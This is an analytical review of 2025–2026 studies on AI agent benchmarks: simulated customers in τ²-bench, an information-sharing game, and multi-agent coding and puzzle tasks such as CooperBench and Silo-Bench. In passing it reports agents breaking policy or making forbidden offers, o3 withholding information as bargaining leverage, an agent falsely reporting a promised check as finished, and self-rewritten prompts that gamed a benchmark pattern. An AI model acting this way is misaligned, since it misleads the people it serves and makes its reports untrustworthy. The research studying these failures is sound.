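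The simulated customer is another source of error. Reviewers found customer mistakes in 47% of airline, 40% of shop and 16% of telecom conversations, though most did not prevent success. Barres and colleagues attribute telecom's lower rate to the customer's tools, which make what the customer can do and report depend on the phone's state.

An agent's score can change considerably depending on which model plays the customer. Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and varied only the customer model. The agent's telecom score ranged from 83.3% to 96.5%, a wider range than the gaps between leading models. In 24.4% of all successful runs, the customer broke its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked. In one telecom run, the customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did, and the run still counted as a success. The language model that judged these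 violations probably missed some, since it found no fault in 23 of the 54 telecom runs where the customer skipped a required action.

Studies with people suggest that simulated customers often make the agent's task too easy. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with people, but in 82.4–84.4% when leading models played the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulators were more cooperative, gave more information up front and were less likely to push back when the agent made a mistake. The people in these studies were playing customers from written instructions, so they may have caused some failures by misreading them.

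Tests with simulated customers can underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with real people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose shop tasks according to how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded in five simulated runs. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs. Part of the first gap is probably chance, since the agent might well have succeeded on a sixth simulated run. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a difference that a test with a single simulated customer would miss.

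One response is to improve the simulator. *InfoPO* (2026) uses rewritten instructions that require simulated telecom customers to check the phone before reporting on it. Phan and colleagues trained models specifically to play customers. Agents' success rates with the trained simulators they tested were within 10.3 points of the rate with people.

Another response is to use simulated customers only to compare agents. Yang and Shi compared two agent designs on the airline tasks, then repeated the comparison with a different model as the customer. The difference between the designs changed by three or four points for two models and by seven for a third, and all three changes could be due to chance. This is some evidence that comparisons are more stable than scores, but we can learn little from it about how often an agent would satisfy real customers.

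### What a correct final state can hide

An airline agent that changes a booking without asking for confirmation leaves the database in the same state as one that asks first. Similarly, an agent might send the phone customer a payment request without checking that the bill is overdue. If the bill happens to be overdue, the phone will still work at the end, even though the agent broke the policy.

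The final state also doesn't record what the agent promised. Yang and Shi used GPT-4.1 to review 415 successful airline conversations by four models. It found a forbidden action or offer in 27 of them (6.5%). The rate was 15.6% for GPT-5 nano and 2.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Including conversations where the agent may have failed to check something or tell the customer something raises the total to 58 (14%), but nobody reviewed those judgements by hand.

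When an agent should refuse a request, the correct outcome is often an unchanged database. The agent can then get the database right by doing nothing, even if it doesn't know which rule forbids the request. Yang and Shi therefore also measure success on only the tasks where the agent has to change the database.

An agent may follow the rules and reach the correct final state without doing all the work itself. In the successful runs in Jain and Sandhu's study, GPT-5.5 made about one fewer tool call on average when the customer volunteered information too early. It still received full credit, although the customer had done part of the diagnosis.

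## An information-sharing game that separates willingness from competence

The simulated customers in τ²-bench often gave away information before anyone asked for it, but agents in a team can withhold information that a teammate has requested. The team's score may be just as low if the teammate asked the wrong agent or failed to use what it received. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a game in which sharing has no downside for the sender, then automated one side of the exchange at a time to see which side was failing.

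### Ten agents and a hundred pieces of information

Ten copies of one model play employees of a fictional company. There are 100 pieces of information, such as "Q4 sales data", and each agent starts with a different set. Every agent always has two open tasks, each requiring four randomly chosen pieces. Submitting a task earns the agent $10,000, and a new task replaces it.

The game lasts 20 rounds. Each agent takes one turn per round, in random order, and can send any number of messages and pieces and submit any number of finished tasks. A public directory lists who holds what. An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy. An agent can also send a false value, which halves what the recipient earns from the task but carries no penalty for the sender.

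The prompt tells every agent to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate. If *x*ᵢₜ is the number of tasks that agent *i* submits in round *t*, its own revenue and the group's revenue are

*R*ᵢ = $10,000 × Σₜ *x*ᵢₜ and *W* = Σᵢ *R*ᵢ.

Sending a piece does not change the sender's own *R*ᵢ, but it can raise *W*. An agent that follows the instruction should therefore always send what others ask for. An agent that cares only about its own revenue has no direct reason to send or to refuse, although it might gain indirectly by withholding the piece until it gets something in return.

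### Where the ceiling of 200 tasks comes from

Suppose all the agents cooperate perfectly. In round 1, an agent requests every piece it lacks, and the holders send them. In round 2, it submits both tasks and receives two new ones, but it cannot request pieces for those until round 3. Each agent therefore completes two tasks every two rounds, and the team completes

10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 cycles = 200 tasks.

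A program that followed this policy averaged 204. It did slightly better than 200 because copies spread during the game, so an agent sometimes already held everything a new task required.

Yadav and colleagues treat 204 as the maximum, but a team could probably beat it by not waiting for requests. If every agent sent all its pieces to everyone in round 1, each could submit two tasks in every later round, for a total of about 380. The game seems to allow unrequested transfers, since some models sent more pieces than other agents had asked for. The percentages below are therefore shares of 204, the total for a team that asks and answers perfectly, which no model reached in the normal game.

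### Automating one side of the exchange

Yadav and colleagues measure cooperation with a version of the game in which a program requests every missing piece on the agents' behalf each round, and the agents decide whether to send it. They measure competence with a version in which a program truthfully answers every request, and the agents decide what to ask for.

The table shows results for eight models from 2025 as percentages of 204 tasks, averaged over five runs. The last column is the product of the two automated scores, a rough prediction of the normal score if asking and sharing were independent.

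| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Sharing automated | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 73% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 22% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14% |
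| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 4% |

In the normal game, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both looked like poor team members, but for opposite reasons. When a program handled sharing, o3 came close to the ceiling, so it could evidently ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks. Automating its requests did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared well when the program made the requests, but automating sharing did not improve its results. GPT-4.1-mini was weak throughout, and even with its requests automated, it submitted only 55% of the tasks for which it held all the pieces.

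The product is within ten points of the normal score for six of the eight models. The other two, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, did far better in the normal game than their scores in the automated versions would predict.

### When automation changes the behaviour

o3-mini's score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when the program took over making requests, even though better requests should not make a team less productive. The agents answered 76.5% of requests, down from 94.6%, and submitted only 60.7% of the tasks that were ready, down from 95.4%. Unwillingness to share cannot explain the drop in submissions, because an agent that doesn't submit a finished task loses its own revenue as well as the group's.

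GPT-5-mini is an even clearer case. When requests were automated, it answered 65.0% of them, up from 45.4%, but its output halved. It also submitted 70.5% of ready tasks, down from 95.1%.

One likely cause is the number of requests. If the pieces are divided equally at the start, an agent holds on average 0.4 of the four pieces that a task requires, so the ten agents together lack about 72 pieces for their 20 tasks. Every round, the program requests all the pieces that are still missing, and as copies spread, it can send each request to more holders. An agent facing a long list of requests may overlook some of them and may also fail to submit tasks it has finished. If so, a low score with automated requests partly reflects the model's difficulty handling many requests at once, which is a problem of competence. Automating submission as well would show how much of the drop came from unsubmitted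 tasks.

Response rates can also rise when the requests improve. DeepSeek-R1 answered 52.0% of requests in the normal game and 95.7% when a program made the requests, perhaps because the program's were clearer. o3's rate barely changed, from 60.1% to 61.7%, so it is the best candidate for a model that was unwilling to answer. All these rates are rough, because an appendix lists o3-mini's as 70.5% instead of 94.6% for what appear to be the same normal games.

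### What the agents wrote about sharing

On every turn, the agents had to explain their strategy in a field called "private thoughts". Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries, from 45 runs, for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. These phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's entries, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. o3 also used words from trading and bargaining about 30 times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

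The researchers conclude that the models with cooperation problems withheld information deliberately. This is plausible for o3, but the keyword search found phrases suggesting this in only 0.1% of o3-mini's entries, although o3-mini did almost as badly as o3 when requests were automated. A keyword search also cannot distinguish a plan to withhold something from a decision not to withhold it. Some of the entries must come from other runs, since o3-mini completed 27 tasks per run in this analysis and 103 in the normal game.

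The entries also raise the possibility that o3 misunderstood the rules. In one, it planned to "await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need". This makes sense only if sending a piece means losing it. The prompt describes sending as a "transfer" and doesn't mention that agents keep a copy. An agent could work this out by seeing that a piece it had sent was still on its list, but an agent that rarely sends anything has few chances to notice.

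In another entry, o3 called a piece with "value 100" a great bargaining chip. The value is only the number the piece contains, and every task pays the same regardless of the number. The prompt mentions revenue, labels each piece with a "value" and lists how many dollars each agent has earned, yet Yadav and colleagues find the trading language surprising because, they say, the game has no financial framing.

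If o3 thought it would lose a piece of information by sending it, one extra sentence in the prompt might have changed its behaviour. Asking the agents whether they would still have a piece after sending it would have tested whether o3 believed this.

### Checking that agents understand the payoffs

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) asked agents about the consequences of helping a partner in a game. Each agent must choose from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only its partner can find out which one, by paying a fee and giving up a reward of its own. The partner must then post a warning, and the agent must act on it. Malenfant measured each of these steps separately.

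In one experiment, a script plays the partner, and the model under test decides whether to help. If it helps, the team earns a reward of 1, of which the model receives a share *α*. Helping costs it the fee *k* and a reward of 0.35, so it comes out ahead only if

*α* > 0.35 + *k*.

With a fee of 0.10, for example, the model has to receive more than 45% of the team's reward. Below that share, helping is still better for the team.

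Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, correctly identified which choice paid them more at least 99.7% of the time, but they behaved very differently. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below the threshold and always helped when it was just above. When helping would leave the model worse off, Claude Opus 4.8 helped 46.3% of the time and Claude Fable 5 helped 97.9%. Misunderstanding the payoffs cannot explain these differences, so they are much better evidence about willingness than o3's low scores.

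Even so, the results did not carry over to the full game, where two copies of a model play together. With the fee at 0.10, Claude Fable 5 paid to find the unsafe option only 26.7% of the time, and its team never succeeded. Only about half of its output was in the required format, which must partly explain these results. As with o3-mini, controlling one side of the exchange seems to have affected more than the part being tested.

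### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to the normal game. The first added an explicit protocol to the prompt, telling agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit as soon as they could. The second paid the sender a $1,000 bonus for each piece of information shared. The third hid the list of agents' revenues. The table shows the average number of tasks completed.

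| Model | Normal game | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden revenues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

The protocol doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Yadav and colleagues say it helped a model that lacked competence, but GPT-5-mini had the highest competence score of all, 95.3%, when sharing was automated. The protocol also tells agents to send what others request, so the gain may have come from sharing. If so, GPT-5-mini had probably failed to work out that maximising the group's revenue meant answering requests, and was not refusing to help in any strong sense.

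DeepSeek-R1 also appears to gain a lot from the protocol, completing 166 tasks in 20 rounds compared with 94 normally, but the normal score is suspiciously low. The model completed 76 tasks in a 10-round version of the game and 215 in a 30-round version, so one would expect about 145 in 20 rounds. The protocol's score is a modest improvement over that.

The bonus helped o3 most, nearly tripling its output, but this may not mean that o3 was capable and only needed a selfish reason to share. Its response rate rose only from 60% to 69%, while its submission of ready tasks, which the bonus does not reward, rose from 45% to 77%. The bonus could also have worked by compensating an agent that wrongly believed it lost the pieces it shared. The bonus is also larger than it sounds. A task initially needs about 3.6 pieces from other agents, so the bonuses add up to more than a third of what the task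 pays.

Hiding the revenues helped o3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini more than the other two changes did, although GPT-4.1-mini still completed only 25 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to do worse, but its results varied too much between runs to be sure. This version of the game also removed public system notices and the agents' record of their own earlier thoughts, so the gains do not show that competition over revenue was the problem.

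As another remedy, Malenfant had the model rewrite its own prompts automatically. This raised the team success of Muse Spark 1.1 from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate at which it paid to help fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The rewritten prompts relied on the fact that the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant removed this pattern from the game, success fell to 12.5%. A higher team score therefore does not show that a remedy has made agents more helpful. Measuring sharing directly is safer. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) does this by calculating the proportion of private facts that their original holders state during a discussion.

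### Does capability predict cooperation?

Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of tasks a model's team completed and the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies (*r* = 0.16). With eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction.

The researchers' main example is that o3-mini outperformed the more capable o3. But in the version meant to isolate cooperation, where requests are automated, the two scored 17.2% and 15.2%. The example shows that a more capable model can produce less in a team, but not that it is less willing to share.

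The company that trained the model looks like a better predictor. With requests automated, the four OpenAI models scored 15–30%, and the four from other companies scored 71–99%. If the company made no difference, the two groups would separate this cleanly only about 3% of the time. This pattern was noticed after the fact in a single game, but *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found something similar in other games, where the company explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than model size, reasoning ability or generation did. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by not cooperating, Anthropic's four frontier models cooperated about 70% of the time and OpenAI's two newest small models less than 7%.

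No one appears to have published a rerun of Yadav and colleagues' game on the models of late 2026. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time in a simpler game. That game is an easier test because cooperating is also the best choice for each player, so even a selfish player should cooperate.

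The broadest recent study, *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), tested 19 models on 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork. To control for competence, it first gave each model all the facts and had it work alone, then scored its teamwork only on the tasks it had solved. Splitting the facts between agents can itself lower performance, even if every agent is willing to share. General capability predicted much of a model's overall teamwork score, although models with nearly the same capability differed by up to 11 points. This is consistent with the eight-model study, whose wide interval allows a fairly strong positive relationship.

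In one group of tasks, a teammate holds the deciding fact without realising that it matters, and the model has to ask for it. Leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of them, and open-weight models passed 30%. In at least 80% of the failures, the model showed no sign of recognising the problem. These tasks resemble the asking side of Yadav and colleagues' game more than the sharing side.

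Wu and colleagues also tested whether models help when nobody asks. In one task, a supplier announces that prices will rise on Monday, and a colleague on leave has an order planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue and placed the order early. Claude Opus 5.5 read the announcement four times but protected only its own orders. It never opened the queue, so it could not have known about the colleague's order, and its failure to help does not show that it was selfish.

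In a closer study of six models, 88 of the 91 failures to help were cases where the model never noticed the need. When it did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. The study's three closed models helped in 92% of runs on a quiet workday and 72% on a busy one, when they had their own work to do and routine messages kept arriving. This makes it more plausible that o3-mini was also overwhelmed by the automated requests rather than unwilling to answer them.

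## The same work done by one agent and by several

Wu and colleagues first give one agent all the facts, which is an example of a solo baseline. If the lone agent usually succeeds and a team of its copies usually fails, the model can do the task, so the team's failures must have something to do with dividing it.

The inference is weaker if the lone agent often fails too, since the team may have failed on problems that no copy of the model could solve. It also assumes that the comparison is otherwise fair. If the lone agent gets more time than the team, or a chance to test its work that the team doesn't have, the baseline also reflects that advantage.

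### Two formulas for the loss

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, define the tax as a difference between two average scores:

tax = *s*_solo − *s*_pair.

Here *s*_solo is the score of one agent with the whole problem, and *s*_pair is the score of two copies of the same model that each have part of it. They also report the tax as a share of *s*_solo. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, use the same ratio for success rates and call it the *relative coordination cost*:

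RCC = 1 − SR(*k*) / SR(1),

where SR(*k*) is the success rate of a team of *k* agents and SR(1) is that of one agent with all the data.

On the hardest level of Silo-Bench, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80% of the time alone and 41% of the time in a team of two. This is a drop of 39 percentage points, or about 49% in relative terms (1 − 41/80).

One formula can show a loss shrinking while the other shows it growing. With enough data for 50 agents, the same model succeeded 26.7% of the time alone, and the team of 50 never succeeded. The difference fell to 26.7 points, while the relative loss rose to 100%. A team cannot score below zero, so the difference must be small when the lone agent rarely succeeds. The ratio avoids this problem but can depend on a handful of solo successes.

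### A maze cut in two

Sun and colleagues took the basic design from *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), which tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each get a map that hides about half of the cells, and together the maps show the whole maze. The agents can talk however they like for up to 50 turns, but they must agree on every move. Another model then extracts their route from the conversation, and a program checks it under many possible coordinate systems, so using an unusual one doesn't count against the pair.

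If the shortest path has *a* steps and the agents' last valid position is *b* steps from the goal, they score (*a* − *b*)/*a*. For example, a pair that stops two steps from the goal scores 0.75 if the shortest path has eight steps.

Davidson and colleagues found that about half of the models solved nearly every maze when one agent had the full map. When one agent had both incomplete maps instead, about a third of the models did significantly worse, so combining the maps was itself difficult for those models. When two copies of a model had one incomplete map each, performance fell for virtually every model.

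In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave coordinates as (row, column) and the other as (column, row). The mismatch wasn't obvious because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are written the same way in both systems. Like the players in Cat and Dog, these agents needed a convention, but they were free to agree on one.

In its first message, OpenAI's o3 explained its coordinates, gave the starting position and asked for the cells it was missing. GPT-4.1-mini explained only what the symbols on the map meant. Weaker models did much better when o3 wrote only the first message and they took over from there, even though o3 had seen only half of the maze. Bringing in o3 later helped less, probably because it tended to copy the style its partner had set.

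An agent might also fail to ask for missing cells because it does not realise that its partner can see them. The prompt in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), an October follow-up, makes this unlikely. It tells the agents that some cells are hidden, that they need to communicate, and that together they have enough information to solve the maze.

### Thirty-two divided problems

Sun and colleagues extended the design to 32 tasks, each divided so that neither half is enough to solve it. Spatial tasks include mazes and street maps, relational tasks include questions about family trees and networks, and constraint tasks include schedules, seating plans and logic puzzles. They tested 11 models from seven companies, mostly from 2024 and 2025, with 50 runs per task in each setting.

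| Task family | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both halves | Two agents, half each | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% |

The relative loss from the first column of scores to the third averaged 28% over all the tasks. The second column is the better baseline, because that agent has exactly the same material as the pair. Having to combine the halves lowered a lone agent's score by only 0.03 to 0.05 points. Giving the halves to two agents lowered it by another 0.10 to 0.27 points, which is 80–86% of the total loss.

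The spatial result warrants some caution because the solo score was 0.748, well below the near-perfect score the method requires. The models could not reliably solve two of the 32 tasks (a crossword and a puzzle about connecting pairs of points), even when they had all the information.

In pairs, the weakest models lost about half of their solo score and the strongest lost little. GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and apparently 0.932 with a copy of itself, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.945 alone and apparently 0.869 in a pair. The study defines the second figures in two conflicting ways, but they do not match the solo scores, so they are probably pair scores. On constraint tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone.

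A strong partner made up for much of a weak model's difficulty. GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.352 with a copy of itself and 0.71–0.76 with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Which model spoke first mattered less than it did in the maze study. There, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini started, while GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano did slightly better when GPT-4.1-nano started.

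### Four ways for a conversation to fail

Sun and colleagues collected 700 descriptions of failed runs, grouped them by theme, and sorted the themes into four stages of a conversation:

- **Unsupported claims.** Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were planning a route on a street map. One listed the walls on its map with rows and columns swapped. The other agent's map showed no walls, so it had no way to spot the mistake.
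- **Unasked questions.** Two copies of GPT-4o-mini took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle. Neither asked the other for a specific fact, and they got one of the 12 entries right.
- **Facts not combined.** Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first step through a maze and then ended the conversation.
- **Answers not recomputed.** In another maze, a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew a combined map with a wall in one cell, proposed a route through that cell, and ended the conversation in the same message.

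A language model then labelled every run. Two thirds of the failed runs had problems at two or more stages, and 13% had none. Four experts checked 100 of the runs, and their majority view agreed well with the model's labels on the first three stages and moderately on the fourth.

Not all of these problems begin with communication. The agent that swapped rows and columns had misread its own map, which a lone agent could also do. Dividing the map made the error harder to catch, because no other agent could see the walls.

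To test whether the four problems caused the losses, Sun and colleagues added four instructions to the prompt. Agents had to give a source for every claim, ask a specific question in their second message, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute the partner's answer before ending. Together, the instructions closed 38% of the gap, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 52%. The gain was largest on constraint tasks (52%) and smallest on spatial ones (27%).

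On spatial tasks, leaving out the instruction to recompute reduced the gain from 27% to 2%. On relational tasks, leaving out the instruction to give sources eliminated the gain. The confidence intervals are wide, so these comparisons are weak evidence about which instruction matters for which type of task.

The study's main results show an overall improvement of 0.079 points, but an appendix gives a rise from 0.402 to 0.439, about half as much. With the instructions, conversations had fewer turns but 43% more text, so some of the benefit may come from writing out more reasoning, as with the extra prompts in LLM-Coordination. The models could evidently do better when told how to talk to each other, but most of the gap remained.

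### Whether the lone agent had an advantage

A pair can correct its answer as it talks, so Sun and colleagues let the lone agent review its answer once. They argue that removing this review would, if anything, increase the tax, which is the drop in score from working alone to working in a pair. But removing it would lower the solo score and so reduce the tax.

This hardly matters for GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, because the review changed their scores by less than 0.01. But it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's solo score from 0.899 to 0.945. If that model's pairs scored 0.869, more than half of its tax came from the review. An agent that reviews its own answer is doing what a pair is told to do in the fourth instruction, so it's debatable which comparison is fairer.

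The limit of 50 exchanges had little effect. About 4% of completed conversations reached it, and leaving them out lowered the average loss from 28.1% to 27.4%.

### From two agents to a hundred

Silo-Bench has 30 computing tasks, at three levels, for teams of 2 to 100 agents. Each agent holds an equal share of the data, and every agent must submit the answer for the whole dataset. A first-level task might be to find the largest number in the data. In second-level tasks, such as computing a running total, each agent mainly needs results from its neighbours. In third-level tasks, such as sorting a long list, any agent may need data from any other.

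The table shows results for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Team size | Level 1: alone | Level 1: team | Level 1: cost | Level 2: alone | Level 2: team | Level 2: cost | Level 3: alone | Level 3: team | Level 3: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15% | 90.0% | 62.0% | 31% | 80.0% | 41.0% | 49% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 33% | 73.3% | 22.0% | 70% | 60.0% | 9.0% | 85% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 46% | 30.0% | 6.0% | 80% | 26.7% | 0% | 100% |

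Each agent's share of the data stays the same size as the team grows, so a lone agent doing the work of 50 has 25 times as much data as one doing the work of two, and it succeeds far less often. With 50 shares, the lone agent, like the team, fails most of the time, so the comparison can no longer show that the model could do a given task alone. The results for pairs are therefore the best evidence of a coordination problem.

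Large teams may also face a stricter test than a lone agent, which needs only one correct answer. Liu and colleagues count a run as successful only if every agent submits the right answer. If each of 50 agents independently had a 98% chance of being right, all 50 would be right only 36% of the time.

The agents usually organised themselves sensibly. When looking for the largest number, for example, nearly all of them sent their results to the same agent. They seem to have understood what the task required. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents are good at gathering information and bad at combining it, partly because DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 88% for partial correctness on the first level but only 62% for success. However, partial correctness on that level is the share of agents whose answers are close enough to the correct one, so the gap could just mean that most agents in a team were right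 and a few were wrong.

Their classification of 301 runs, about half of them successful, supports a more mixed explanation, in which agents failed to gather the facts at least as often as they failed to combine them. In 112 runs, agents submitted answers before hearing from enough of the others. One agent in a team of 100 submitted after contacting only 28 others. In 90 runs, agents submitted different answers from one another, and in 86 they had all the data but computed the wrong result. Some runs may be counted in more than one of these groups.

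All three models in the study are open-weight models from 2025. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of them, averaged 37% over all levels and team sizes.

### Two features in one program

The puzzles above make coordination easy to measure, but they have little practical use. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary programming work instead. They wrote 199 features for 12 open-source libraries and combined them into 652 pairs. The two features in a pair are compatible, but they usually require changes to the same part of the code. In 77% of the pairs, the researchers' own separate solutions conflict.

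Each agent sees the description of one feature and works on its own copy of the code. It can send messages but cannot see its partner's changes. When both have finished, a program merges their changes, using a small model to repair trivial conflicts, and runs the tests for both features. In the solo baseline, one agent builds both features.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
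| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Models with better coding ability still did worse in pairs. MiniMax-M2 ranked in the middle of the group when working alone but lost the largest share in pairs. The weakest coder had the smallest loss, only 11 of the 652 tasks.

Fewer turns cannot explain the gap, because each agent can take up to 100 actions, which gives a pair up to 200 for the same two features. Khatua and colleagues also saw no improvement from raising the limit. The lone agent has the advantage of being able to run its code with both features in place and fix whatever breaks, whereas the paired agents never see the merged program. Human programmers would normally be able to repair a bad merge, so some of the loss comes from the test not letting agents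 correct their mistakes about each other's code after the merge.

### Messages that prevent conflicts but not failures

Agents spent up to 20% of their actions on messages, which reduced merge conflicts. With a plain merge, GPT-5's success rate was 20% with messages and 14% without. When the program also tried to repair conflicts, the rate was 28% either way, so the messages mostly prevented a problem that software could fix afterwards. Averaged over the five models, success was 17.1% with messages and 17.6% without.

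The most useful messages were early and specific. When the first message contained a plan, 29% of runs had conflicts, compared with 51% otherwise. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names.

An agent can know where its partner will edit without knowing what it will write. In one task, two agents each had to add an option to a function that groups items in a list. One option controlled whether the grouping was case-sensitive, and by default it should not be. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. The first agent mentioned the correct default, but the second later reported the opposite value in a status update, and neither noticed the discrepancy.

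Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each one a cause:

- **Expectation (42%):** a partner has clearly explained its work, but the agent acts as if that work did not exist.
- **Commitment (32%):** an agent does not do what it promised. One agent promised a check at particular lines and reported it as finished, but the merged code did not contain it.
- **Communication (26%):** the information never arrives. One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer.

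With 50 runs, these shares are rough. The true share of expectation failures could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 56%.

### Newer models and shared code

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (June 2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying today's best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when paired. By then, the project behind the benchmark had tested GPT-5.5 in several other kinds of team. In one, the agents shared a code repository through the version-control system Git, so each could fetch the other's changes. In another, a lead agent combined a helper's work with its own, using a shared task list and notes.

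| Harness for GPT-5.5 | Pairs of features | One agent | Two, messages only | Two, shared repository | Lead and helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 50 | 48% | 26% | 56% | 62% |
| Codex | 636–652 | 56% | – | 51% | 61% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 50 | 56% | – | 42% | 58% |

The first row comes from CooperBench's study of which team features matter, the second from CooperBench (2026)'s run on the full benchmark, and the third from its comparison of harnesses.

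When two agents could exchange messages but not share code, GPT-5.5 lost 46% of its solo success rate, about as much as the older GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sharing the code removed most or all of the loss in the Codex harness, but not in the other one. Small differences in the 50-pair rows mean little, because a second Codex run on the same pairs gave 54% for one agent and 50% for two with a shared repository, reversing the order from the first run.

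On the full set, the lead and helper beat the lone agent by about six points, a difference just large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. Their median time was longer, at 4 minutes 23 seconds against 3 minutes 50 seconds. After the helper finished, the lead spent about two more minutes combining and testing the code.

The agents with a shared repository seem to have succeeded in a similar way, often because one agent ended up with all the code, much like the lone agent in the baseline. Only 13% of their pairs of patches merged cleanly. Another 32% were identical, and in the rest the patches conflicted and the program used only the first agent's. CooperBench describes the identical patches as a failure in which one feature replaces the other. But 51% of the pairs passed, so at least 38% must have passed with a single patch that contained both features.

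Working in sequence has the same effect. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) reports results on 14 pairs with especially strong overlap. Agents succeeded on eight pairs when one finished and handed its work to the next with a written agreement about how the parts should fit. A lone agent succeeded on five, and agents working in parallel succeeded on two.

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns agents' recurring problems into rules that the software enforces. In a sample of 47 pairs, two agents using it succeeded on 28, while a lone agent with the same model succeeded on 26. That difference is too small to show that the team did better, but the team avoided the loss that the researchers report for the benchmark's official two-agent setting.

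Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the 652 pairs from their main result because they judged them broken. If nobody can solve those pairs, the highest possible score on the full benchmark is 72%, so GPT-5.5's score of 56% when working alone is much closer to the maximum than it looks. Broken pairs lower the scores of both lone agents and teams, so they have less effect on the relative loss from working in a team. GPT-5.5 is no longer among the strongest models, and the loss may be smaller for the strongest models of late 2026.

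### A wrong belief about a partner's work

In planning notation, a partner's action can delete a fact that an agent's plan relies on. Suppose one agent writes code that calls a function with two inputs, while its partner changes the function to require three. The first agent knows the programming language and the task, and its code works when tested alone. It lacks one fact about the current state of the program, which it could learn only from its partner or its partner's code.

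*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) tested this situation with tasks built around 12 helper functions in Django, a framework for websites. Changes that worked separately interfered with each other 97% of the time. The researchers designed the tasks to produce such conflicts, so the 97% is not an estimate of how common they are. When an agent received an accurate message about its partner's finished change, 82% of the failures disappeared. In most of these cases, then, the agent could do the work once it had the missing fact, so it makes sense to count the wrong belief as missing world knowledge.

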